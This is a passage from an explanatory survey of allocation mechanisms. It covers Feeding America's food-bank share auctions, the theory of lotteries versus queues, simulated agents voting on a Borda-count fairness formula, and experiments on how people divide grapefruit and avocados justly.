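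Some budgets may have been quietly adjusted, however. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann found that a few food banks' spending didn't match their calculated Goal Factors. The largest gap was for a food bank in an area known for poor access to food, and he suspects that food banks ask the committee for bigger budgets.

### Estimating what the warehouses held

Altmann wanted to know which features of the Choice System produced its benefits. He obtained the winning and losing bids from 26,617 auctions held between January 2014 and October 2017, covering 165 food banks. The data didn't include what each food bank had in stock, which largely determines what it wants, so he inferred its stock from its bids.

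After a food bank wins a load, its chance of bidding on the same type of food falls by about 35% and takes days to recover. A quick recovery probably means that clients are taking that food faster than local donors replace it. Food banks also bid more selectively when more food is on offer. When ten loads of dried food are available, a food bank has about a 3.5% chance of bidding on each. When thirty are available, the chance falls to about 1.3%, so the total number of bids barely changes. This suggests that storage space is limited.

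Altmann used these patterns to estimate each food bank's storage costs, preferences and changing stocks. He focused on the 90 food banks that had won at least 50 loads, which together took 94% of the food. He then simulated how they would have fared under the old queue and several other systems.

The table gives the value of each system in tons of food a day, weighted by need. The scale runs from 0, where Feeding America delivers nothing, to 320, the average daily supply under the Choice System. A system with a value of 215 benefits food banks as much as 215 tons a day would under the Choice System.

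| System | Value | Tons delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Random loads in proportion to need, with almost no right to refuse | −383 | 320 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 |
| Old queue, with up to ten offers per load | 215 | 227 |
| Queue with offers to every food bank | 232 | 303 |
| Auctions, one load at a time | 270 | 295 |
| Choice System, with many loads auctioned together | 320 | 300 |

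The Choice System is worth 105 tons a day more than the queue. Altmann reports this as a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, measured against the 320 tons supplied. Measured against the queue's 215 tons, the gain would be 49%.

On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off under the Choice System, and none was significantly worse off. The food banks that tended to lose had lower Goal Factors than average and had done well under the queue by accepting almost anything that others refused.

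The estimate excludes fresh produce, because Feeding America stopped auctioning it partway through the period and sent it to the one or two urban food banks that had been taking nearly all of it. The estimate also holds the supply of food fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from the extra donations.

### How much of the gain came from asking

Altmann splits the 105 tons into three steps:

- Offering each load to every food bank, instead of about ten, adds 17 tons, or 16% of the gain.
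- Replacing yes-or-no offers with bids adds 38 tons, or 36%. Each load now goes to the food bank that wants it most at that moment.
- Auctioning loads in batches instead of one at a time adds 50 tons, or 48%.

Batching helps because a food bank that sees one load at a time may fill its last space with rice in the morning and have no room for the cereal that arrives in the afternoon. If it sees both at once and prefers the cereal, it can bid only for that. The same problem arose under the queue, where food banks were about three times as likely to accept any given load because they didn't know when the next offer would come.

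Only the second step measures the value of asking food banks how much they want something. Wider offers give more food banks a chance to accept food, and batching gives them more information before they decide. Feeding America could have offered food more widely without collecting bids, and that alone would have delivered as much food as the Choice System. But the food would have been worth 88 tons a day less, because more of it would have gone to food banks that wanted it less.

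It is uncertain how much bidding and batching each contribute. Altmann's 95% intervals run from 4 to 66 tons for bidding and from 16 to 83 for batching. The estimates may also depend on the order of the steps, since he added batching after bidding and couldn't simulate batches without bids. The effect of batching alone is therefore unknown, except that it would be zero if food banks had no way to act on what they saw.

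The 105 tons also understates the loss from not asking at all, because food banks could already refuse loads under the queue. In Altmann's model, taking away nearly all of that right and assigning loads at random in proportion to need was worse than delivering nothing, because food banks had to collect and store food they had no room for. The interval is wide, from −543 to −171, and depends on how he models storage costs. Even so, letting food banks refuse loads seems to matter far more than everything Feeding America added in 2005.

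### Why an invented currency worked

Prendergast points out that organizations rarely use invented money to allocate resources, even though the idea is simple. He emphasizes two conditions that made it work for food banks. Food banks stay in the system indefinitely, so they can save shares for later. More than a million pounds of food also arrive every day, so a food bank that doesn't like today's loads probably won't have to wait long for a better one. In a single sale, leftover shares would be worthless, so every food bank would spend its whole budget on whatever was available.

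Shares also have no use outside the auctions. A food bank can't buy more of them with donations or sell them to pay its staff, so when it spends shares, it gives up only the other food they could have bought. Because spent shares go back to the food banks, bidding uses up nothing of value, unlike a system in which people must wait for hours to get what they want.

The designers' model in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* treats each day as a separate market in which food banks spend all their shares. In practice, food banks spend a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations run short, according to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025).

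### Shortcomings

A high bid can reflect a large budget as well as a strong need. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* describes a Missouri food bank that wanted a truckload of baby formula during the 2025 government shutdown. A New York food bank won it for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. Even if the Missouri food bank had had enough shares, spending them all at once would have kept it from bidding on other food for a while, because it gets only a few new shares each day, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks*. The New York food bank may have needed the formula just as badly, but the bids can't show whether it did. Altmann estimates that a share is worth up to four times as much to some food banks as to others.

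The system also takes bids from food banks rather than from the people who eat the food. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) points out that a food bank submits one bid for each load even though its clients may want different things.

The quality of donated food has fallen since 2005, according to Chicago Booth, because discount stores now buy much of the surplus that companies used to give away. Some of the wealthier food banks, which mainly wanted the expensive items, have largely stopped bidding. Prendergast concludes that the system "needs some reengineering".

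Tokarski criticizes how a single market combines need with choice, because all food banks face the same prices and need affects only their budgets. In his model, the organizer can generally do more good by setting aside a different mix of food for each group of recipients, according to what that group values unusually highly. He also suggests selling mixed bundles at a discount, for the same reason as his faster waiting list for housing applicants who will take any suitable unit. Food banks with few local donors are short of everything, so they would accept a mixture, while those with plenty of donors would hold out for cereal. The drawback is that some buyers would get food they would rather swap.

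Sutton reports that Feeding America is considering a simpler change. After 20 years of auctions, prices are so predictable that it could post them and let food banks buy directly, as in a supermarket. That would be quicker and easier to understand. But when demand jumps, as it did during the shutdown, posted prices could cause a rush in which the best-staffed food banks get to the baby formula first.

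## Free tickets by lottery or by queue

Food banks bid with an invented currency, so their bids use up nothing of value. An organizer who gives away concert tickets only once has no such currency, and may not want to sell the tickets either. *When Money Shouldn't Buy* (Huesmann and Wambach, 2025) finds that banning money suits an organizer who doesn't want access to depend on wealth, if wealth is very unequal.

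A lottery gives every applicant the same chance and doesn't require them to say how much they value a ticket. A queue gives the tickets to whoever waits longest, usually the people who want them most, but their waiting benefits nobody. Economists call such effort a wasteful signal. An organizer who cares about applicants' total benefit has to decide whether finding the keenest people is worth the time they lose.

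### One ticket and two people

Suppose two people want one ticket. Each person's value for the ticket is the maximum number of hours they would wait if they were guaranteed to get it. The organizer knows how values are distributed in the population but not what these two people's values are.

In a lottery nobody waits, so the expected total benefit is the average value of the ticket. In a queue, the keener person gets the ticket but has to wait as long as the less keen person is willing to. If both have to decide in advance how long to wait, they split the waiting differently, but the total is the same on average. The queue's net benefit is therefore the average gap between the two people's values.

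The table compares three distributions of values. In the uniform case, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the exponential case, the chance that a value exceeds *v* is *e*^(−*v*). In the Lomax case, it is 1/(1 + *v*)². This distribution has a heavy tail, so one person in 100 would be willing to wait more than nine hours, compared with about one in 8,100 in the exponential case.

| Spread of values | Keener person's value | Total waiting | Net benefit, queue | Net benefit, lottery |
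|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lomax, shape 2, mean 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

*Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments* (Chakravarty and Kaplan, 2010) works out the uniform case and a version of the Lomax case with all values doubled. The queue does better than the lottery only when one person is likely to value the ticket far more than the other. For any particular pair, the queue does better if the higher value is more than three times the lower.

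### The hazard rate

Imagine a line that contains everyone who would wait at least *v* hours. The hazard rate at *v* is how fast people would start to leave if the organizer made them wait a little longer, as a fraction of those still in line:

*h*(*v*) = *f*(*v*) / (1 − *F*(*v*)),

where *F*(*v*) is the share of people with values below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the density of people at *v*.

In the uniform case, the hazard rate is 1/(1 − *v*), which rises with *v*. Anyone still in line after 54 minutes will leave within the next six. In the exponential case, the rate is always 1, so the same fraction of the people still in line leaves every minute. In the Lomax case, it is 2/(1 + *v*), which falls as *v* rises, because most people who have already waited for hours would wait for many more.

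*Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) shows why this determines the best method. Let *x*(*v*) be the chance that a person who values the ticket at *v* gets it. This chance can't fall as *v* rises, because if a less keen person found it worth waiting for a better chance, a keener person would find it even more worthwhile.

Someone whose value is higher than *v* by a tiny amount *d* can wait just as long as a person with value *v*. They then have the same chance, *x*(*v*), of getting a ticket that is worth *d* more to them, so they gain an extra *x*(*v*) × *d*. Net benefit therefore rises with value at the rate *x*(*v*). If values start at zero, the net benefit of a person with value *v* is the sum of these small gains from 0 to *v*.

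Raising the chance at one value therefore helps everyone with a higher value, who make up a share 1 − *F*(*v*) of the population. Adding this up over all values gives

average net benefit per person = ∫ *x*(*v*) (1 − *F*(*v*)) d*v* = the average of *x*(*v*)/*h*(*v*).

The formula no longer contains the waiting time. The organizer should give the best chances to people with the largest 1/*h*(*v*), as far as possible without letting *x*(*v*) fall as *v* increases.

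- If the hazard rate never falls, 1/*h* is largest for the least keen. The organizer can't favor them, because keener people would copy them, so the best available option is to give everyone the same chance. A lottery is best.
- If the hazard rate never rises, 1/*h* is largest for the keenest, so a contest of wasteful effort, such as a queue, is best.
- If the hazard rate rises in some places and falls in others, the best method generally ranks people over some ranges of values and draws lots within others.

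In the uniform case, a queue gives a person with value *v* a probability *v* of getting a ticket, and 1/*h* is 1 − *v*. The average of *v*(1 − *v*) is 1/6 per person, or 1/3 for both, as in the table.

The result depends on values starting at zero. If everyone's value rises by an hour, the lottery's net benefit also rises by an hour, but the queue's stays the same because people wait an hour longer. In the Lomax case, the lottery's net benefit would then be 2, while the queue's would still be 4/3. This favors lotteries for things that everyone badly wants. Making the wait more pleasant doesn't raise the queue's net benefit either, because if comfortable chairs make each hour half as unpleasant, people wait twice as long.

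### Mixing the two

Suppose two people each value a ticket at ten hours times the square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the hazard rate first falls and then rises. A lottery and a queue both yield an average of 3.33 hours after subtracting time spent waiting, but a queue with a cap yields 3.68. Under the cap, the organizer counts only the first 17 minutes of waiting and draws lots if both people reach that limit. Anyone who would wait more than about 38 minutes for a guaranteed ticket waits the full 17 minutes, so the method still screens out people who hardly want the ticket, without making the others compete for hours. Chakravarty and Kaplan use the same example on a smaller scale.

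When the hazard rate rises and then falls, the order reverses, so most people enter a lottery and those who make a great effort get guaranteed places. The New York marathon works roughly this way. Runners who complete enough approved races or meet a qualifying time get in automatically, and the others enter a lottery.

An organizer who doesn't know how people's values are distributed can also choose between the methods at random. With two people and one ticket, Hartline and Roughgarden suggest a lottery two thirds of the time and a contest the other third. The keener person wins the contest by waiting as long as the other was willing to wait. The expected net benefit is then always exactly two thirds of the keener person's value.

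The number of tickets doesn't affect which method is best, because the hazard rate depends only on people's values. But it does affect how much the organizer loses by not selling the tickets, since someone else receives the money a buyer spends, while nobody receives the time people spend waiting. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 tickets, and their values are exponentially distributed with an average of one hour. Neither a lottery nor a queue can then yield more than 100 hours of benefit, after subtracting time spent waiting, although the 100 people who value the tickets most would value them at about 330 hours in total.

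### When some people have more free time

A retired person may outwait a nurse who wants the ticket more. Chakravarty and Kaplan allow for this by letting people differ in both how much they value the ticket and how burdensome they find waiting. The table shows two of their examples, in which each person has a number *t* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| | Value of the ticket | Cost of each hour | Net benefit, queue | Net benefit, lottery |
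|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen people have more time | *t* | (1 − *t*)² | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| People with the most time aren't keen | *t*(1 − *t*) | (1 − *t*)³ | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The longest a person will accept waiting is the value divided by the hourly cost, which is *t*/(1 − *t*)² in both rows. The same people would therefore wait the same number of hours in both cases, so an organizer can't tell the cases apart by watching the line. Yet the queue is better in the first case, and the lottery is better in the second, where those who wait longest hardly want the ticket but have almost nothing else to do.

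### Using what the organizer can see

So far the organizer has had no way to tell applicants apart. *What money can't buy* (Condorelli, 2012) allows for visible differences between them. If hazard rates rise, the best method is a priority list that ranks people by the average value for their type and ignores their individual values. Suppose fan club members have values spread evenly from 0 to 2 hours and other people from 0 to 1. The best rule then gives the ticket to a member, which yields 1 hour on average, whereas a lottery between a member and a non-member yields 0.75.

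If hazard rates fall as values rise, the organizer should use both visible differences and effort to allocate tickets. Suppose values in both groups follow a Lomax distribution with shape 2, and average 2 hours for members and 1 hour for non-members. Under Hartline and Roughgarden's general formula, a member gets the ticket over a non-member unless the non-member's value is more than an hour higher.

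These calculations assume that people can't change the attribute. If membership is cheap, people will join just to get the ticket. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies rules under which people waste effort inflating the attribute. Suppose a university admits everyone with at least 80 marks, and each extra mark gained through otherwise useless coaching costs a student a twentieth of what a place is worth. Anyone less than 20 marks short would gain by buying enough marks to get in. If the chance of a place instead rises by five percentage points per mark, from zero at 70 marks to 100% at 90, nobody gains by buying marks.

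In Li and Qiu's model, the organizer wants to choose deserving people and to limit the effort applicants waste. When there are many applicants and places for a fixed share of them, the best rule is to choose at random among those near the cut-off. These applicants are almost equally deserving, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

### Applying for aid in person

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, tested effort as a way to screen applicants for an aid program in 400 Indonesian villages. The program paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households on a list, gave them a proxy means test and enrolled those who passed. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the test. The trip cost the average household about $1.70 in time and fares.

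Recipients in the villages with applications consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, and the poorest households were twice as likely to get the money. This was partly because officials' lists had missed some poor families, who could now apply. Applicants were also poorer than their possessions suggested, so the choice to apply provided information that was missing from the formula. Even if officials had tested every household in the other villages, the recipients there would still have been better off on average than those in the villages with applications.

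But only about 60% of the very poorest households applied. Some applicants also understated their possessions at the site, where nobody could see their homes. When officials later visited most of those who had passed, they found that about a third did not qualify.

A statistical model by Alatas and colleagues suggests that richer households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. The usual argument for making people wait, that richer people lose more income by waiting, doesn't seem to be the main explanation here. Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned some villages a more distant site and required both spouses to attend in others. Neither change improved the selection, and the longer distance discouraged rich and poor in similar proportions.

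Those households must have been very pessimistic about passing, or have disliked the trip for other reasons. At average costs and payments, a household with a 1.3% chance of passing could expect to recover the cost of the trip within a year. Even households that consumed more than twice the program's limit could have a 5–10% chance.

This is only a partial test of the theory, because the government wanted to find the poorest households rather than maximize everyone's total benefit. Households also couldn't improve their chances by waiting longer than others, so little was wasted. In the survey sample, 754 households applied and 73 received the money. Applicants together spent roughly $18 per recipient, while each recipient got $130 in the first year alone. If households had competed for places by waiting, the waste could have grown until it used up much of the benefit. The experiment supports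 combining a small, fixed burden on applicants with a test of need, but it gives no reason to increase that burden.

### Before and after the draw

In May 2007 a property manager in Exeter, England, had 23 flats to sell and more than 1,000 interested people. She sold them first come, first served, and called this the fairest way. Two weeks later, Brighton's education director called a lottery for school places the fairest solution. Hersch and Rowe argue in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* that a lottery suits cases where some people will never get the good, because it at least divides the chances fairly. They think a queue suits a bottleneck, where everyone gets the good eventually.

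A lottery treats all applicants equally before the draw, so nobody has reason to envy another person's chance. It is also strategy-proof, though people can still gain by entering more than once.

A lottery with equal chances is not Pareto-efficient before the draw. In the uniform case, each person expects a benefit of 1/4. If the ticket always went to the keener person and nobody had to wait, each would expect 1/3, so both would prefer that arrangement. The organizer can't achieve it just by asking who is keener, because both would claim to be. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues prove in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2026) that outcomes that depend on chance almost always have this defect when values vary continuously.

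Another method, for two people and two objects, reveals more about their preferences without wasting anything. If both people prefer the same object, each starts with a half chance of getting it and bids part of that chance for the other object. This method produces the largest total benefit of any that uses no payments and gives people no reason to lie, but it still relies on chance and is inefficient.

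A lottery guarantees very little after the draw. The loser may want the ticket ten times as much as the winner and will envy the winner. An organizer who ranks people by merit or need can point to the winner's higher rank, but one who runs a lottery can say only that the loser had the same chance.

A queue makes the loser worse off than a lottery would, because the loser has also waited, but it can reduce envy. Suppose two people want one ticket, each values it at between 0 and 10 hours of waiting, with all values equally likely, and each must decide in advance how long to wait. A person with value *v* then waits *v*²/20 hours. Someone with a value of 3 waits 27 minutes and loses to someone with a value of 9, who waits just over four hours. The loser doesn't envy the winner, because a ticket worth three hours isn't worth a four-hour wait. But a loser with a value of 8, who waited more than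 three hours, does envy the winner, because they would gladly have waited four hours to get the ticket.

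## A simulated community that votes on its own formula

Computer scientists at Imperial College London simulated a community that divides a resource using a formula that combines many grounds for a share. The simulated recipients vote on how much each ground matters. An organizer who draws lots, by contrast, doesn't have to decide which facts entitle someone to a larger share.

### Seven grounds for a share

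The grounds come from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose book *Distributive justice* (1967) criticized the utilitarian theory of distribution. As Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, summarize it, Rescher found that different writers had wanted to treat people:

- as equals,
- according to their needs,
- according to what they actually contribute,
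- according to their efforts and sacrifices,
- according to how useful their services are to society,
- according to supply and demand, or
- according to their ability, merit or achievements.

Rescher argued that none of these is adequate alone. He held that people should get what they have a legitimate claim to, and that the grounds for a claim vary with the situation. Gordon (2024) quotes some of his later examples in *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice Is a Virtue*. The winner of a race gets the prize, a worker gets a wage while an onlooker gets nothing, and a ship's captain earns more than the cabin boy. Achievement justifies the prize but not the wage, which depends on work done. Someone therefore has to decide which grounds apply, how to combine them and what to do when they conflict.

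### A pool that is always too small

Jeremy Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth turned this into a procedure for software agents, programs that could, for example, each manage the electricity of one house. The agents share a common pool, and each round has four steps:

1. Each agent has a supply of its own and a need that is larger than its supply, both between 0 and 1.
2. It puts some or all of its supply into the pool and requests an amount.
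3. One agent, the head, allocates the pool.
4. Each agent takes something from the pool, possibly more than its allocation.

The rules require agents to provide everything they have, to request no more than they need and to take no more than their allocation. Agents can monitor what another agent takes, but not its true supply or need, and monitoring uses up some of the pool. Each agent can gain by breaking all three rules. If they all do, each has only its own supply to rely on, and the community collapses.

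### From grounds to a queue

The formula ranks the agents by eight recorded quantities. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) lists the quantities and the direction of each ranking.

| Ground | Recorded quantity | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation | Lowest |
| Equality | How often the agent has received anything | Lowest |
| Equality | Satisfaction | Lowest |
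| Need | Average request | Lowest |
| Contribution | Average amount provided | Highest |
| Effort | Rounds spent in the community | Highest |
| Social usefulness | Rounds served as head | Highest |
| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | Highest |

The model leaves out merit, which Pitt and his coauthors considered irrelevant in this setting.

Some of these quantities measure the grounds only roughly. An agent that provides all 0.2 of its supply ranks below one that provides 0.4 and withholds 0.3. Newcomers rank last for effort no matter how much they do, and the agent that runs the queue moves up in it for doing so.

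The rankings are combined by a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place. With *n* agents, first place earns *n* points, second place *n* − 1, and so on down to 1. Agent *i*'s score is

*B*ᵢ = *w*₁ × *b*₁ᵢ + *w*₂ × *b*₂ᵢ + …,

where *b*ₖᵢ is the agent's points in ranking *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that ranking. The head starts with the highest score and gives each agent its full request until the pool runs out.

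### One round with three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C use only three rankings, with equal weights. The table shows their averages so far and the points they earn.

| | Average allocation | Average request | Average provided | Equality points | Need points | Contribution points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
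| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If each agent provides and requests its usual amount this round, the pool holds 1.10. B comes first and gets 0.50, C gets the remaining 0.60, and A gets nothing.

The weights look like those in the workshop's split budget, but they apply to ranks instead of amounts, so agents can gain from transfers. If C credited 0.06 of its average provision to A, A would overtake B on contribution and C would still rank first. All three agents would then tie at 6 points, and B would lose its lead without changing its behavior.

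### Satisfaction and leaving

Each agent has a satisfaction score *σ* between 0 and 1, which changes after every round:

- *σ* + *α*(1 − *σ*) if its allocation is at least as large as its request,
- *σ* − *βσ* if its allocation is smaller.

The constants *α* and *β* set how fast satisfaction rises and falls. An agent leaves for good once its satisfaction has stayed below a threshold for a fixed number of consecutive rounds.

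Suppose all three agents start with a satisfaction score of 0.5, *α* and *β* are both 0.2, and an agent leaves after three rounds below 0.3. After the first round, B and C rise to 0.6 and A falls to 0.4. If this repeats every round, A's score falls to 0.32, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16, and A leaves after the fifth round. When *α* and *β* are equal, an agent's long-run average satisfaction is the fraction of rounds in which it gets its full request.

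Getting almost all of a request therefore counts the same as getting none of it. This is a serious handicap for rationing, the main alternative Pitt and colleagues tested, which works like the equal-awards rule for creditors. Rationing would give each of the three agents about 0.37, less than any of them requested. Everyone's satisfaction would fall every round, and all three would leave after the fifth. Yet A and B would be worse off on their own, with only 0.30 and 0.35. They would leave because they are programmed to do so when dissatisfied, whereas under the core a group leaves only if it can secure more alone.

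The model also calculates a separate utility for each agent, which rises with every extra unit the agent obtains. But this utility does not affect whether the agent stays.

### Voting on the weights

At the end of each round, every agent ranks the grounds by how high each ground placed that agent. Another Borda count adds up the votes, with tied grounds sharing their points. A ground gains weight if its total is above average and loses weight if its total is below average.

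| Voter | Equality | Need | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

The average total is 6, so need gains weight, equality loses weight and contribution stays the same. A has just received nothing, and the vote reduces the weight of equality, the only ground that favors A.

A would be better protected in the full model. It has received something less often than the others and is now the least satisfied, so it would also come first in the other two equality rankings.

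### What the simulations found

Pitt and colleagues ran the model with randomly generated mixtures of agents that followed the rules and agents that cheated. They compared rationing, the full formula with fixed weights, and the same formula with weights set by vote. Pitt and Mertzani also list random allocation among the alternatives.

One central test was whether the community survived. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis argue in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that when resources are scarce and nobody is in control, whether a method of distribution lasts matters more than whether it is optimal. Only the version with voting produced a lasting community that benefited the agents that followed the rules. When those agents could choose among several communities, they also preferred the ones that used voting.

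To measure fairness, Pitt and colleagues divided each agent's total allocation by its total requests and calculated the Gini index of the results, which is 0 when every agent has received the same fraction. The version with voting was fairer than rationing or fixed weights. Single rounds were often quite unequal, but the totals evened out, a pattern that Pitt and Mertzani plot over 100 rounds. For example, if two agents each request the whole pool every round and take turns getting it, the index is 0.5 for any single round, but 0 for their running totals after every second round.

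Pitt and colleagues' overview ranks the methods but doesn't report how large the differences were. The comparison with rationing is weak evidence for voting, since any method that fills whole requests has an advantage when satisfaction is all or nothing. The comparison with fixed weights is more informative because both versions use the same queue. It suggests that adjusting the weights helps, though some other set of fixed weights might have done as well.

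The better results for honest agents are less surprising, because several of the rankings reward agents for providing more and taking no more than allowed. The experiments set each agent's tendency to cheat in advance, so they show which agents the formula rewards, but not whether cheaters would change their behavior in response to it.

### When a request stands in for need

Oddly, the agent that asks for least appears to rank first for need. Pitt and colleagues describe the ranking by average allocation as running from lowest to highest, and Pitt and Mertzani mark average requests with the same upward arrow.

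This discourages exaggeration, which was one of the designers' aims, but it also penalizes agents that really need a lot. In the example, A needs 0.90 and comes last. If the ranking ran the other way, A would have 7 points and come first, and its request would take 0.90 of the 1.10 in the pool. But then any agent could move up by asking for more.

Under the current ranking, A could do better by asking for less than it needs. If it had always requested 0.45 and the other two rankings were unchanged, A would have ranked first for need, had 7 points in total and received its 0.45. It would count as fully satisfied in both the model and the Gini index, although it had only half of what it needed. An agent that exaggerates distorts the index in the opposite direction, because it counts as underserved even when its real needs have been met.

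Neither direction solves the problem, because the only evidence of an agent's need is what it asks for. A liver patient's blood tests can also be misleading, but they measure something other than the patient's request.

Rescher might also object to the use of satisfaction. In his later work, he held that a fair division should depend on people's claims and not on how they feel about their shares. Gordon recounts Rescher's example of three readers who share three mysteries, three histories and three romantic novels. One book of each kind per reader is strictly fair. Giving each reader their favorite kind would please everyone more, but Rescher considered that a separate question from fairness. By that standard, disappointment would not justify moving an agent up the queue.

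### Votes are reports too

This formula relies on two kinds of reports, requests and votes, so unlike a purely attribute-based rule, it isn't strategy-proof.

Suppose an agent ranks first for both effort and contribution and last for need. If it votes honestly, the totals are 5.5 for effort, 6 for contribution and 6.5 for need, so effort loses weight and contribution stays the same. If it pretends to prefer contribution to effort, the totals become 5, 6.5 and 6.5, and contribution gains weight. If weights move in fixed steps, effort loses no more than it would under the honest vote, so the agent is better off. The simulated agents never do this, because they are programmed to vote according to their actual ranks.

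Honest voting could also weaken the parts of the formula that reward cooperation if enough agents provide little and take too much. These agents rank low for contribution and for supply and demand, so they will tend to vote against both grounds.

A community can try to exclude such agents first. In an earlier experiment that Pitt and colleagues describe, agents voted on how to admit and expel members. Even when each agent started with a 20% chance of following the rules, groups eventually formed in which nearly every member did. This result depended partly on the assumption that agents copy the majority, since the program made each agent more likely to comply whenever most of its group had complied. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues point out that exclusion can also fail as a punishment, because an agent that already refuses to take part may lose nothing by being excluded.

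In another experiment, each check for cheating used up some of the pool, and agents checked more often whenever they detected cheating. With no limit on checks, frequent cheating led them to use the whole pool on monitoring, which left nothing to allocate. Pitt and colleagues concluded that excessive monitoring and overly strict punishment can wreck a community as easily as cheating can.

### From software to households

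Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, propose using the formula among neighbors who share electricity from solar panels and small wind turbines. Smart meters would record what each household provides and takes, residents would vote on the rules, and a separate procedure would settle disputes. They argue that the meters now common in Europe are unsuitable because outside companies control them. They report no trial of the design, so it doesn't show whether residents would accept the results. Ospina and Sánchez have since proposed a related model for computer networks with no central controller.

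Letting members change the rules also creates what *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* calls a "fundamental dilemma for systems design". A community needs enough freedom to adapt its formula as its members' values change, but the same freedom lets a majority vote down whichever ground protects a household in A's position. A minimum weight for each ground would limit the damage, but someone would have to choose the minimums.

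## Experiments on which divisions people accept

The simulation's designers programmed its agents to be satisfied or dissatisfied. Economists and psychologists have studied what real people accept by asking them which divisions are just, having them bargain for money, and varying whether they can state their case.

### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes to answer a single question at the end of their entrance exam.

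In the need version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. In the taste version, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the belief version, nobody knows how much of the vitamin the fruits contain, but Jones believes a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado has none, while Smith believes each has 50.

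Other respondents saw versions in which Smith got less from the fruit. The table shows the percentage who chose each division. In every row but the first, Smith gets all the avocados and whatever grapefruit Jones doesn't get. A dash means the question didn't list that option.

| Division | Need, Smith gets 50 | Need, 20 | Need, 9.1 | Taste, Smith pays 50¢ | Taste, 20¢ | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
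| Half of each fruit to each man | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Jones gets 2 grapefruit | – | – | 38 | – | – | – |
| Jones gets 4 | – | 82 | – | – | 6 | – |
| Jones gets 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Jones gets 8 | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones gets 9 | 8 | – | – | 24 | – | 4 |
| Jones gets all 12 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 7 |

In the first need version, 82% of respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit, which provides each man with 800 milligrams. When Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, the equal division gives Jones four grapefruit and provides each man with 400 milligrams. Again, 82% chose it. Giving Jones all the grapefruit would have produced 1,440 milligrams in total instead of 800, so these respondents gave up 44% of the possible vitamins for equality.

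The taste version uses the same numbers, with cents in place of milligrams, but at first only 28% of respondents equalized the two men's benefits. When Smith's willingness to pay dropped to 20 cents, only 6% did. The most common choice in both cases was to give Jones all the grapefruit, which produces the largest total benefit.

### Why need and taste differ

Any rule based only on how much each person benefits from each good must treat the two versions alike. Most respondents treated them differently, so such a rule can't match their judgments, however it weighs the benefits. A rule that did match them would also have to take into account where the benefits come from.

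People seem to want compensation mainly where an outsider has some chance of verifying the facts, which is partly good news for attribute-based rules. A doctor can measure how well Smith absorbs a vitamin, but only Smith knows how much he likes grapefruit. If an organizer compensated people for weak tastes, Smith could claim to value fruit at 20 cents instead of 50 and get eight grapefruit instead of four.

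But respondents didn't want the organizer to ignore tastes. Treating Jones and Smith as equals without asking what they like would mean giving each man half of each fruit. Only 9% and 12% of respondents chose that division in the taste versions, and nearly everyone else wanted Smith to have the avocados that Jones detests. Respondents considered tastes to avoid waste, but most didn't try to compensate for a lack of enjoyment.

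People also limit how much they will compensate for need. When Smith's body gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, Jones has to give up ten of the 12 grapefruit for both men to get about 200 milligrams. Only 38% chose this division, and the rest preferred one that was better for Jones.

Another version allowed the same combinations of health benefits as the first need version but changed how the fruit produced them. Smith now needed only avocados, while Jones needed one avocado for every two grapefruit. The share who gave both men 800 milligrams fell from 82% to 37%, and 38% chose a division that gave Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. One likely reason is that this division also looks equal, since each man gets six avocados, the only fruit they both need.

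It can also be hard to tell a need from a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. An organizer who compensates for needs but not tastes has to decide whether the materials are a need, and the sculptor gains if the organizer decides they are.

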